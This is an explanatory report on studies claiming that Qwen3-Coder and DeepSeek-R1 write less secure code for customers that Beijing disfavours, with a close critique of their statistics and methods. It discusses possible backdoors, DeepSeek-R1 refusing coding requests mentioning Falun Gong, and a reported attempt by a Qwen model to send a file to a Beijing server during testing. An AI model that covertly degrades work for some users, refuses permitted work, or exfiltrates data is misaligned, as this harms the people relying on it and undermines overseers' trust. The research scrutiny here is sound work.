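# Bruce Schneier's post on bias in Qwen3-Coder and the evidence behind it

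## What Schneier posted and the background to it

On 26 October 2026, the American cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier published *Bias in Qwen3-Coder Model* (2026), a blog post that pointed readers to a study of Qwen3-Coder. Qwen3-Coder is an AI model from the Chinese technology group Alibaba that writes software. Hirundo, a company that sells a service for repairing AI models, reported in the study that Qwen3-Coder writes less secure code when a developer tells it that the customer is a US defense contractor or a Hong Kong democracy group.

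Schneier's own part of the post is very short. He opened with the words "Interesting research", linked to Hirundo's blog, pasted in Hirundo's summary and added one sentence: "I would like more details on how the bias was removed." The summary makes four claims:

- Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to produce an app that an attacker could break into when the customer was a US defense contractor than when it was a Chinese one.
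- When the customer was a Hong Kong democracy group, the risk that one user of the app could read the other users' secrets was 28% higher.
- An explicit request for secure code did not close the gap. Even with one in the prompt, apps for the American contractor were open to attack 27% more often than apps for a neutral customer.
- Hirundo altered the model to remove its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), and all three gaps went away. On ten other coding tasks the altered model built working apps as often as the original.

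Schneier did not test any of this himself or endorse a particular figure. In his title and closing sentence he assumes that the model had a bias, but he gives no reason of his own. The 19% figure comes from Hirundo, so citing Schneier for it is citing a secondhand source. Schneier's request for details was fair, because Hirundo's summary gives the result of removing the bias but not the method.

### The companies and the model

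Alibaba is best known for online retail and cloud computing, but its Qwen team also develops one of the most widely used families of AI models and releases many of them for free download. Ben Luria, who wrote up the study for Hirundo, a much smaller firm, calls the company's treatment of Qwen3-Coder "Westernization" in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (2026). The resulting model is free on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, but Hirundo sells the service of evaluating and fixing models for organizations that run them, as the anoni.net community (2026) noted in *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*. Because of this commercial interest, the security columnist Tom Uren advised treating the research with some skepticism in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* (2026).

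Alibaba released Qwen3-Coder in July 2025. The large version has 480 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 35 billion of them for each fragment of text, which makes it less expensive to run. TechForge's *Alibaba's AI coding tool raises security concerns in the West* (2025) gives these figures and reports the first warnings. Within weeks of the release, Jurgita Lapienyė, chief editor of the news site Cybernews, called the model "a potential Trojan horse". Her case rested on Chinese law, which obliges companies to cooperate with the state, and on a count of nearly 1,000 AI-related vulnerabilities at large American firms, not on tests of the code that Qwen3-Coder writes.

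Hirundo tested Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, not the large version. The name indicates that the model has about 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time, and that its developer trained it to follow instructions. A model this small can run on a well-equipped desktop computer, so it suits a company that wants to keep its code in-house, but it is worse at programming than the large version. In the four points that Schneier quoted, the model is called only "Qwen3-Coder", and its size appears only in the address of the link to the altered model, so a reader could easily think that the result covers the whole family.

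Alibaba has since released newer models. Qwen3-Coder-Next came out in early 2026 and has 80 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026). Qwen3.8-Flash-Next followed on 24 August 2026, and users had downloaded it more than three million times by late October, according to Cornelißen's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that it has 125 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, and that Alibaba described it as an early preview of the Qwen4 design. In mid-November Alibaba unveiled a new flagship, Qwen4-Max, which ranked near the top of the coding benchmarks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

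The study concerns the small version of a model family that was already fifteen months old when Hirundo published. Hirundo's coding experiment cannot show whether the newer models share the behavior. The result is still relevant because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, and companies often keep using a model long after its successor is released.

### Terms

The *weights* of a model, here the same thing as its parameters, are the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds. An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The study was possible because Hirundo could run Qwen3-Coder on its own machines, change the weights and run it again. Outsiders can't do this with a model that is available only through a company's website. Users can also run an open-weight model without contacting Alibaba, which removes a common worry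 about Chinese AI, that their data will end up on servers in China. But as Luria pointed out, open weights do nothing about flaws in the code that the model writes.

A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's request. A firm that builds software for one client might write, "You are a programming assistant. The application is for a US defense contractor." The model then receives those two sentences before every request for a login page or a payment form, and the employee who types the request may never see them. Hirundo's experiment kept the coding task the same and changed only the customer identified in a phrase of this kind.

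A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker can exploit. For example, a web service may check that a visitor has logged in but not which visitor it is, so anyone with an account can open anyone else's records. Human programmers often make this mistake. A *backdoor* is a hidden weakness or behavior that someone put in on purpose. Outsiders can rarely tell from the code whether a flaw was intentional.

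Hirundo does not apply this distinction consistently. Luria described earlier studies by two other companies, CrowdStrike and Booz Allen, as early evidence of backdoors. Uren observed that CrowdStrike had suggested the behavior might be an unintended side effect of political training. Booz Allen said that its evidence does not show backdoors, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. Hirundo concedes, in an appendix summarized by the anoni.net community, that its study cannot establish whether anyone introduced the gap deliberately.

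The percentages in Hirundo's summary are relative increases, meaning the change divided by the starting rate. Attacks succeeded against 59% of the apps for the Chinese contractor and 70% of those for the American one. The difference is 11 percentage points, and 11 divided by 59 is about 0.19, hence "19% more likely". The 19% compares the American contractor with a Chinese one, while the 28% and the 27% use a neutral customer as the baseline. For the 27%, both prompts also included a security instruction. Because of these differences, comparing the three figures directly doesn't show that the Hong Kong group fared worst.

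### The comments under the post

Eleven comments followed, and several went further than Schneier had. A reader signing as Wat asked whether the bias was real or random. By Hirundo's own statistical tests, chance is an unlikely explanation for any of the three gaps, but Wat could not have learned this from the text Schneier quoted. Wat also asked who would tell a coding model the identity of the end user. In Hirundo's experiment, the developer's system prompt did, but that does not show how often real system prompts name a customer.

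Wat's third point was that an easy way for an adversary to get Western companies to install a model it had tampered with would be to announce that a popular open-weight model has communist bias and offer a cleaned version that works better. Wat had no evidence that Hirundo had done this, and the argument is not evidence against Hirundo's data. But a company that replaces Alibaba's file with Hirundo's must then trust Hirundo instead of Alibaba. A commenter named lurker made a similar point more gently, saying that anyone may adjust open weights, but few users have the skill, and the rest have to trust somebody who does.

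A university group with modest hardware could test this doubt by repeating the comparison. The original model and the altered one are free to download, as is BaxBench, the benchmark that supplied Hirundo's coding task and the attacks. The anoni.net community looked for a third-party replication and had found none by 1 November 2026.

Other readers, guessing from outside the company, tried to answer Schneier's question about the removal. C.T. guessed that Hirundo had used a polished form of a hobbyist technique that edits a model's weights directly to add or remove a tendency. Clive Robinson thought one could retrain the model with human feedback that reverses the feedback its maker had used, but said he had no specifics for this model. Luria joined the thread that same afternoon to give Hirundo's account. K.S raised a risk unrelated to code, writing that a model that subtly slants its answers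 could nudge public opinion, and did not see how anyone would reliably detect it.

### How the claim reached Schneier's blog

Hirundo's study was the third in a line of tests by private companies. The main dates run as follows:

- September to November 2025: The press picked up a finding by CrowdStrike, a US security company, about DeepSeek-R1, a model from a different Chinese developer. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* dates from September. The full account, CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, came out in November. Earlier public research had mostly tried to coax forbidden or openly political answers out of DeepSeek, whereas CrowdStrike examined the code.
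- June 2026: Newspapers and trade sites covered a report by Booz Allen, a consulting firm that works for the US government, on tests it had run in May. The firm compared four Chinese models with an American one, and Qwen3-Coder showed the largest change when the prompt mentioned the US government. Booz Allen's *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code* recommends a ban on the Chinese models it tested.
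- 21 October 2026: Hirundo published. The trade press had the story within hours, and Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, led with the 19%.
- 26 October 2026: Schneier posted.
- 29 and 30 October 2026: Uren discussed the study in the newsletter *Seriously Risky Business*, and Uren's piece ran the next day on Lawfare, a site about law and national security.

Only CrowdStrike, Booz Allen and Hirundo measured anything. The later items repeated Hirundo's numbers, in Uren's case with useful caution, so the story reached more readers in late October without any new evidence.

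The story also appeared during a political argument over Chinese models. According to a figure Luria cited, Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the previous year. Two committees of the US House of Representatives had been investigating American companies' use of these models since April. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the CCP published their joint report. One of its findings is that the behavior and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Hirundo's study raises roughly the same worry, which gives both the sellers of repaired models and Alibaba's American competitors a receptive audience.

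### Alibaba's response

Alibaba appears to have said nothing publicly about Hirundo's study. The anoni.net community had found no response from the Qwen team by 1 November 2026, and none had appeared in the English-language press by early December. Alibaba may have issued a statement in Chinese that foreign outlets missed.

Alibaba has been just as quiet about similar claims. When Booz Allen's report appeared, none of the firms behind the four Chinese models answered a request for comment, according to Fox News' *Chinese AI models raise sleeper agent fears*. On the day of Schneier's post, Cohere, a Canadian competitor, made an unrelated accusation that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a file to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing during a security test. Alibaba was not immediately available for comment outside business hours, AsiaOne reported in *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach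 Beijing server in test* (2026). Inquiries from two technology publications had also gone unanswered when Cornelißen wrote the next day.

Alibaba responds differently to accusations with legal consequences. In June 2026 the Pentagon put Alibaba on its list of Chinese military companies, and Alibaba objected publicly, sued and won a preliminary victory. In November the US Commerce Department added a Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, to the Entity List, which restricts a firm's access to American technology. On 24 November the Chinese business news site 每经网 reported the company's reply in *阿里巴巴回应子公司被列入美实体清单* (2026). An Alibaba spokesperson said that the listing was a mistake, that Apex had never transferred advanced chips under US export control, and that the company would use every legal means to protect its rights. Given that pattern, Alibaba's silence about Qwen3-Coder is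 weak evidence of anything, but it does mean that nobody outside the company has heard from the people who know how the model was trained.

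## The Hirundo experiment on Qwen3-Coder

Hirundo had Qwen3-Coder write the same program 1,160 times and varied what the model knew about the customer. The program was a web service in which people sign up, log in and store a private piece of text, a "secret" that nobody else should be able to read. The request for it was the same every time. Apart from a security instruction that Hirundo added in some runs, the system prompt differed only in the phrase that identified the customer. Luria gives the size of each group:

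| Customer in the system prompt | Security instruction | Apps |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody named | no | 190 |
| A local football fan club website | no | 190 |
| A US defense contractor | no | 190 |
| A Chinese defense contractor | no | 190 |
| A Hong Kong democracy advocacy group | no | 190 |
| Nobody named | yes | 70 |
| A local football fan club website | yes | 70 |
| A US defense contractor | yes | 70 |

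A language model picks each fragment of text partly at random, so the same prompt yields a different app each time. One leaky app for a Hong Kong group is therefore not evidence of bias, and Hirundo had to compare rates across many apps. Luria writes that Qwen3-Coder built the app thousands of times, but the total is that high only if it includes another 1,160 apps from the altered model, which Hirundo gave the same prompts.

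Hirundo pooled the two harmless prompts into one neutral control of 380 apps. Using both made sense because a prompt that names no customer is shorter than one that does, and almost any change of wording can affect a model's output. The football fan club, which Hirundo borrowed from Booz Allen, adds a customer without adding politics. Hirundo also followed Booz Allen's practice of swapping a single phrase. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code Technical Appendix* describes one fixed sentence about a helpful assistant that generates code, with the customer attached at the end.

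Hirundo ran the downloaded weights itself, so no filter on Alibaba's servers could have changed the code. The differences therefore came from the model, the prompts or chance.

### How BaxBench attacks a running app

The task and the attacks come from *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark designed to measure whether models can write complete backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server and handle the data. It combines 28 scenarios, each describing one application, with 14 frameworks (ready-made toolkits for building web services) in six programming languages, for a total of 392 tasks. Hirundo's main experiment used one scenario.

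A BaxBench test proceeds in four steps:

1. The model receives a specification. It lists the app's endpoints, the addresses to which other programs send requests, and the form that each request and reply must take.
2. The benchmark software starts the model's code in a Docker container, a closed-off environment on the test machine, so that an attack cannot damage anything else.
3. Functional tests send ordinary requests to the endpoints and check that the replies are correct.
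4. Exploits, which are scripts that carry out an attack, send hostile requests to the same endpoints. Some of them also search the app's files and database afterwards, for example for passwords that the app has stored in a form that is easy to crack.

Security experts wrote the exploits by hand. For each scenario, they listed attacks that seemed likely to work, then added more after studying sample solutions from people and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Because the exploits use only the app's endpoints and stored data, the same script works whether the model wrote the app in Python or Rust. Each scenario's exploits cover 3.3 types of weakness on average.

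The most important weakness Hirundo found was a missing ownership check, according to *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?* (SecurityLab, 2026), a report in the Russian security press. To exploit it, an attacker only has to open an account, log in and request someone else's secret.

If an exploit works, the app is insecure and the flaw clearly matters in practice. If every exploit fails, the app may still have a flaw that nobody wrote a script for. Hirundo's rates are therefore minimums for the share of insecure apps for every customer.

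Many security studies instead use static analysis, in which a tool searches the source code for suspicious patterns without running it. Vero and colleagues rejected this because such tools raise false alarms, miss entire classes of flaws and need separate support for each language and framework. SecurityLab reports that Hirundo scanned 1,840 of the apps with Semgrep, a widely used static analysis tool, and a set of rules from Meta. The scanner flagged two of the apps, while BaxBench's exploits succeeded against 1,144 of them. SecurityLab points out that this result applies to that set of rules and not to Semgrep in general. Scanners can easily miss a flaw such as a missing ownership check, because there is no bad line of code to find.

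### Which apps Hirundo counted

Hirundo's scoring differed from BaxBench's. For each model, Vero and colleagues report the share of its apps that pass every functional test and the share that both pass those tests and withstand every exploit. An app that fails a functional test gets no credit for security, because nobody would put it into use.

Hirundo tested every app that ran, including those that failed part of the functional check. Luria explains that a compact model like this one fails the full check most of the time, so requiring a full pass would have excluded most of the sample. Luria adds that every app counted as hackable was running, with working registration and login, so apps that crashed on startup could not have inflated the totals.

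I think this choice is defensible, but it makes the headline figures ambiguous. An app has to work to some degree before anyone can break into it, so the customer phrase could raise the hackable rate by making the model write more apps that work. Suppose exploits succeed against 80% of working apps whoever the customer is. If 87% of the apps for the American contractor worked and 74% of those for the Chinese contractor did, the hackable rates would be 70% and 59%, as Hirundo found, even though the working apps were equally secure. The leak figures have the same problem, because an app that cannot return a secret to its owner usually cannot return it to a stranger either.

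These numbers are invented, and nothing suggests that the American contractor got more working apps. Comparing how many apps passed the functional tests for each customer could rule this out. In its summary, Hirundo makes that kind of comparison only between the original and altered models, on other tasks.

### The results

Hirundo measured whether an app *leaks*, meaning any logged-in user can read every other user's secrets, and whether it is *hackable*, meaning at least one of BaxBench's attacks broke into it. The anoni.net community's account, *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, gives the rates below for hackable apps, and SecurityLab gives the rates for leaks.

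| Measure | Group with the higher rate | Comparison group | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackable | US contractor, 70% | Chinese contractor, 59% | 19% |
| Leaks | Hong Kong democracy group, almost 47% | Neutral, about 37% | 28% |
| Hackable, with security instruction | US contractor, 74% | Neutral, 59% | 27% |

Dividing 74 by 59 gives an increase of 25% rather than 27% because both percentages are rounded. If 52 of the 70 American apps and 82 of the 140 neutral ones were hackable, the rates are 74.3% and 58.6%, and the increase is 27%.

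Uren observed that more than half of the apps failed even in the best case, so anyone planning to use the model's output would need other checks anyway. Of 190 apps for each contractor, about 133 (70%) were hackable for the American one and 112 (59%) for the Chinese one, a difference of about 21. At the Chinese contractor's rate, the American contractor would still have received roughly five in six of its hackable apps.

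Models from outside China also write insecure code. In early 2025 Vero and colleagues tested eleven models from six providers, including American and European ones, and found exploits that worked on about half of each model's otherwise correct programs. These figures can't be compared directly with Hirundo's, because the models are now long out of date and the figures cover all 392 tasks. Newer models do better, but Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*, reported slow progress as recently as 30 October, with Claude and GPT-6 in the lead.

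### What the three comparisons can separate

The comparison between the two defense contractors is the cleanest. The prompts differ only in the word "US" or "Chinese", so the type of organization cannot explain the difference in results. But the comparison doesn't show which customer the model treats unusually. The American contractor might get worse code than an ordinary customer, or the Chinese contractor might get better code. Luria's title, which says that the model writes weaker code for Beijing's adversaries, assumes the former. Checking this requires comparing both contractors' hackable rates with the rate for neutral customers under the same plain prompt, and Hirundo left that comparison out of its summary.

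The 59% for neutral customers in the last row of the table can't be used as the missing figure. It matches the 59% for the Chinese contractor, but the match is meaningless because only the neutral group's prompt included a security instruction.

Hirundo did use a neutral baseline for the Hong Kong group, a football fan club, but the prompts differ in several ways at once. Unlike the fan club, the democracy group is political, is in Hong Kong, and is an advocacy organization. The model might write leakier code for campaigning groups everywhere, perhaps because it associates them with small volunteer websites that have few security requirements. Adding a Hong Kong chess club and a democracy group in Portugal would have helped separate these factors with little extra work.

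The comparison with a security instruction has a similar weakness, since the American contractor differs from the neutral customers both in nationality and in being a defense firm. The comparison is mainly useful to developers, many of whom would expect a plain request for secure code to solve the problem. SecurityLab describes the instruction as a direct demand to follow security guidance and avoid common vulnerabilities. With it, 74% of the American contractor's apps were hackable, compared with 70% without it. The smaller group had only 70 apps, so a four-point rise is well within the noise. There is no sign that the instruction helped this customer, and no reason to think it made matters worse.

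Each customer also appears in only one wording. The 190 apps for "a US defense contractor" give a fair estimate of that phrase's effect, but a less reliable one for American defense contractors in general, because "an aerospace supplier in Texas" might produce a different rate. The two neutral prompts are not political, so any difference between them shows how far an arbitrary phrase can move the hackable rate. If naming a football fan club shifts that rate by five points, an 11-point shift for a defense contractor is less impressive.

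### Could the gaps be chance?

Hirundo concluded from p-values that chance is an unlikely explanation for the three gaps. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the customer made no difference. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, and SecurityLab reports that Hirundo used this threshold.

The published rates allow a rough check of the gap between the contractors. The calculation below is not Hirundo's. It uses rounded rates and assumes that all 190 apps count in each group, which gives 133 hackable apps for the American contractor and 112 for the Chinese one.

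- The difference between the two rates is 21/190, or 0.1105.
- If the customer made no difference, the best estimate of the common rate is 245 out of 380, or 0.645.
- The standard error, the typical size of a difference that arises by luck alone, is then √(0.645 × 0.355 × (1/190 + 1/190)), or about 0.049.
- The observed difference divided by the standard error is z ≈ 2.25.
- For a z of 2.25 in either direction, p is about 0.024.

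So if the customer did not matter, a gap this large would occur in about one in forty experiments. A more cautious version of the test, which accounts for apps coming in whole numbers, gives a p of about 0.032. Both figures are below 0.05, which is consistent with Hirundo's conclusion.

The assumption about the 190 apps probably matters little. Hirundo scanned 1,840 apps, 60 fewer than the 1,900 that the two models wrote without a security instruction, so perhaps a few dozen did not run. If these were spread evenly over the groups, leaving them out would hardly change the result.

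The same arithmetic gives a p of about 0.018 for the leaks, taking 89 of 190 apps for the Hong Kong group and 139 of 380 for neutral customers. For the prompts with a security instruction, p is about 0.025. None of these results is overwhelming evidence, and the size of each gap is also quite uncertain. For the two contractors, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well) runs from about 1.5 to 21 percentage points. That corresponds to a relative increase of 2% to 38%, with the quoted "19% more likely" near the middle.

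### The choice of task and of comparisons

The evidence is weaker than these p-values make it look, partly because of how Hirundo chose the task. According to the anoni.net community, which cites the study's appendix, the company first ran a small pilot on 11 tasks and kept the one with the clearest gap. This helps find an effect worth studying but is a poor way to estimate how common the effect is. Even if the customer made no difference on any task, there would be about a 43% chance that at least one of the 11 would show a gap with p below 0.05.

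Hirundo selected this task for its gap in the pilot, and how much that skews the result depends on whether the totals include the pilot's apps. If Hirundo built all 190 apps per customer after choosing the task, the rates are a fair measurement for that task, because luck in the pilot does not carry over into new samples. If it added the pilot's apps to the totals, the gap is somewhat too large. In either case, the 19% applies to a secrets app, not to Qwen3-Coder's code in general, and the average gap over all 11 tasks was almost certainly smaller than the gap on this one.

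The other problem is that the more gaps a researcher tests, the more likely one is to look significant by luck. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With three tests, p has to be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. None of the three gaps meets that threshold on the rough calculation above, though the gap for leaks comes very close, and the exact counts could put it on either side.

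I would not put much weight on that failure by itself. The three headline comparisons use separate sets of apps: the contractors' apps under the plain prompt, the Hong Kong and neutral apps, and the apps with a security instruction. Chance would therefore have had to produce a result supporting Hirundo's hypothesis three separate times. If Hirundo had chosen these three tests in advance, the combined evidence against chance would be strong, even though each result is modest.

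The main problem is that Hirundo had many more comparisons to choose from. Four types of customer form six pairs, and two measures per pair give 12 possible tests under the plain prompt. The prompts with a security instruction allow two more. The headline results use a different measure or a different comparison group each time. If Hirundo had settled on a single hypothesis beforehand, it would more likely have reported one measure against one baseline for every customer. The mixture suggests, but doesn't prove, that Hirundo looked at all the comparisons and put the clearest gaps in the summary.

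It still seems likely that the customer phrase changes the security of this model's code on this task. If none of the 14 gaps were real and the tests were independent, three or more tests would have p-values as low as these in about one of every 200 studies. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because many of the tests share a group of apps and so aren't quite independent. The size of the effect is poorly known, and the published figures are more likely to overstate it than to understate it.

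### The limits that Hirundo states

Hirundo is more careful in the appendix than in the headline. According to the anoni.net community, the company acknowledges in the appendix that it tested one model on one task, picked the task because it showed a clear gap, and deliberately chose the American and Hong Kong customers as edge cases. It also leaves the question of intent open and says that small models write vulnerable code for everyone, so it measured an additional risk on top of an already high one.

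Choosing extreme customers makes sense for a first test. If a model's code varies with the customer's politics, the variation should be easiest to see with a defense contractor and a democracy group, and a null result there would have been informative. But the experiment gives no estimate for the customers that most developers have. A hospital in Ohio or a shoe shop in Leeds may get the same code as the football fan club.

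Luria is less cautious in the main text, writing that the research "proves the vulnerability is in the weights". In one sense this is trivial, because when a model runs locally, a consistent reaction to a prompt can only come from its weights. The evidence for the more interesting claim, that political alignment in the weights causes the gap, comes from Hirundo's experiment with the altered model, not from the comparisons described here.

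### The state of replication

As of early December 2026, nobody outside Hirundo appears to have repeated the experiment. SecurityLab wrote on 29 October that an independent check had cast doubt on Hirundo's original conclusions, but it may have meant a critical reading of the published numbers rather than a repeat of the experiment.

Hirundo has since published on a different problem. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) deals with small models that decide which requests an AI system should answer or block.

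An attempt to replicate Hirundo's result might fail. A researcher who posts under the name gersonkroiz tried with colleagues to reproduce CrowdStrike's related finding about DeepSeek-R1 and failed. The group warned that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design and that they had no background in security, so the failure may be weak evidence about DeepSeek. Hirundo's experiment should be easier to reproduce because BaxBench supplies the specification and the exploits, so nobody has to judge by eye, or with another language model, whether the code is safe.

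A replication would have to be larger than the original to settle much. If the true rates are exactly 70% and 59%, a new experiment with 190 apps per group would miss p < 0.05 about 40% of the time, even though the effect is real. Lowering that to 20% would take about 300 apps per group, and more if the true gap is smaller than the published one, which it may well be.

A group would learn more from running several of BaxBench's 27 other scenarios, with a few different wordings for each customer and one main comparison announced in advance, than from building another thousand secrets apps. The obvious main comparison is the American contractor against neutral customers, on hackable apps, with no security instruction. It would show whether the model writes worse code for the American customer than for an ordinary one, which the comparison with a Chinese contractor does not show.

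## Earlier tests by CrowdStrike and Booz Allen

CrowdStrike and Booz Allen looked for the same effect before Hirundo did. CrowdStrike used 50 coding tasks and Booz Allen used eight, whereas Hirundo's main experiment used one. CrowdStrike had a language model read and grade the code, and Booz Allen combined a similar review with automatic scanning, but neither company attacked a running app. Both published fewer numbers than Hirundo, which makes their headline figures harder to check.

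### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese startup DeepSeek released in January 2025. A reasoning model writes out its working before it gives an answer. CrowdStrike used the raw 671-billion-parameter model rather than DeepSeek's app or online service, whose extra filters might have changed the results. It also tested several Western models and a smaller model derived from R1.

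Each system prompt started with "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". CrowdStrike added up to two trigger phrases, one describing the kind of customer, such as "for a financial institution", and one giving a place or a group, such as "based in Tibet" or "run by the Falun Gong", a spiritual movement banned in China.

CrowdStrike tested 121 configurations of the 24 customer phrases and eight places or groups in the published list. That total fits a design in which 13 named organizations, including CrowdStrike, appeared on their own, while the other 11 customers and the option of no customer each appeared with every place or group and with none (12 × 9 + 13 = 121). CrowdStrike combined each configuration with 50 coding tasks from ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography, and sent each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

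CrowdStrike had too many answers for people to grade, so it used a language model as a judge to score each one from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check the judge, one person graded 85 randomly chosen answers by the same rules. The judge was right about whether the code was vulnerable in 91% of them.

If the judge's 9% error rate applies evenly to all customers, it makes the gap of about eight percentage points look smaller than it really is. For example, if the judge misgrades 9% of the secure answers and 9% of the vulnerable ones, measured rates of 19% and 27.2% correspond to true rates of about 12% and 22%, a gap of about ten points.

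Errors that depend on the customer would be more serious. Code for a Tibetan bank may have the word "Tibet" in a comment or a file name, and such words may also affect the judge, which is itself a language model. With only 85 hand-graded answers for 121 configurations, CrowdStrike could not have ruled this out. Removing the names from the code before grading would have helped, but CrowdStrike does not mention doing so.

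### How much the Tibet figure shows

Without a trigger phrase, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. That is respectable, since *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) gives 16% for a Western open-source model in the same test. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system (software that runs machinery such as pumps or power stations) based in Tibet, DeepSeek-R1's rate was 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, and its introduction says "up to 50%". The rise is 8.2 percentage points from a base of 19%, a relative increase of 43%.

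Each configuration had 250 answers, five for each of the 50 tasks, so the 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers, compared with 47 or 48 for the baseline. Taken alone, this difference has a p-value of about 0.03 on the same rough test used above for Hirundo's two contractors. A test that compared the answers task by task might give a somewhat lower p-value.

The words "up to" suggest that CrowdStrike picked the largest increase it found among the politically sensitive phrases. Six of the eight places and groups are sensitive in Beijing (Hong Kong, Taiwan, Tibet, the South China Sea, Uyghurs and Falun Gong), and if each appeared in 12 configurations, CrowdStrike had 72 rates to choose from. If none of these phrases had any effect and the true rate was 19% everywhere, the highest of the 72 would still be about 25% by chance. If the true rate was 21%, which is quite compatible with a measured baseline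 of 19%, the highest would be about 27%. So the 27.2% is close to what chance alone could produce. Uren also suspected that the report might be cherry-picking, and pointed out that CrowdStrike gives no rate for Taiwan, for Hong Kong, or for anything in Tibet except industrial control systems.

The choice of baseline further weakens the figure. CrowdStrike compared requests that mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet with requests that mentioned no customer, so the 8.2 points include any effect of the words "industrial control system". That effect seems considerable. In September 2025 the Washington Post reported earlier figures from CrowdStrike's research, and according to the passage Slashdot quoted, 22.8% of DeepSeek's answers had flaws when the request was for a program to run industrial control systems. The 27.2% rate for Tibet is only 11 more vulnerable answers out of 250, and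 chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. The September figure may come from an earlier round of tests or average over several prompts, so this comparison is approximate, but it suggests that Tibet accounts for only about half of the published increase.

CrowdStrike probably has better evidence than the number it led with. If each place appeared in 12 configurations, the company has 3,000 answers for Tibet and another 3,000 for the same customers with no place named, enough to detect a difference of two or three percentage points. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code, and it may have used pooled totals like these. But it gives no rates or p-values for them and does not say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons.

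Two other details from the September coverage complicate the political interpretation. The effect was largest for the Islamic State, with flaws in 42.1% of answers when the group was to run the control systems. Western governments are as hostile to the group as China's is, so a model that writes worse code for any customer with a bad reputation would show the same pattern. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* also reports that the most secure code was for American clients, so any bias DeepSeek-R1 had in favor of China's government did not extend to everyone that government regards as a rival.

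### The Uyghur web app and the refusals

In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 to build a complete web app called "Uyghurs Unchained", a larger task that combined several trigger phrases. The app worked and looked finished, with a signup form, a user database and an administrators' panel. But it never checked whether visitors had logged in, so anyone could open the panel and read the users' data, which could endanger people whom a government may be watching.

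CrowdStrike repeated the request and found severe flaws every time. In 35% of the versions, DeepSeek-R1 also stored passwords with weak protection or none. When CrowdStrike asked for a football fan club's website instead, the flaws were much milder. This comparison is CrowdStrike's closest to Hirundo's experiment, because both involve a whole app and an access-control flaw. But it is little more than an anecdote, because CrowdStrike does not say how many times it repeated either request, and the prompt contained several trigger phrases, so nobody can tell which mattered.

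The refusals are the study's best-supported result. DeepSeek-R1 declined 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, while the Western models almost always wrote it. This difference is far larger than any gap in code security that CrowdStrike published, and recognizing a refusal takes no expert judgment. DeepSeek-R1 often planned the program in detail in its reasoning, sometimes with pieces of code, and then answered with a one-line apology. CrowdStrike had bypassed DeepSeek's online filters, so the refusals must come from the model's weights.

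Refusals can also distort the security figures. A 45% refusal rate leaves about 137 of the 250 answers in a Falun Gong configuration. If the model refuses some kinds of task more often than others, those 137 answers cover a different mix of tasks from the baseline, and that alone could change the rate of vulnerable code.

### Booz Allen's test of five models

Booz Allen's study began with a large commercial customer that wanted to use Chinese models for programming. While testing one of these models, Booz Allen's researchers noticed odd results, as they explained in a webinar. In May 2026 they set up a broader experiment with four Chinese models (Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) and one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company published its conclusions in *What's in America's Code?* (2026), along with a technical appendix on the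 experiment's design.

In four of the eight tasks, the model had to write a new program, such as a payment page or an internal console for administrators. In three it had to add a feature to existing code, and in one it had to find ten flaws that Booz Allen had planted in an app of about 700 lines. The system prompt opened with the same sentence as CrowdStrike's, followed by one of 27 endings. These included American, Chinese and politically sensitive customers, four harmless ones such as a personal blog, and no customer. The customers included the US defense contractor and the Hong Kong democracy group that Hirundo later used.

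The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* gives a total of 3,389 test runs. The main report gives "more than 2,800 trials" and does not explain the difference. Either number is small for the design. Eight tasks, 27 endings, two languages and five models make 2,160 combinations, so even 3,389 runs average fewer than two per combination. Booz Allen repeated what it calls key tests up to 15 times, which leaves even fewer runs for the rest.

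Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of the runs for vulnerabilities, or 30%, and gives refusals as the reason. Refusals can hardly explain all of the other 70%, because the five models refused only 35% of the time on average in a separate set of prompts designed to provoke refusals. There is no obvious reason why they would refuse twice as often when asked for a bank's login system. Perhaps Booz Allen also left out runs that produce no new code, such as the search for planted flaws. If the scored runs were spread evenly, each model had seven or eight for each of the 27 endings, across all tasks and both languages.

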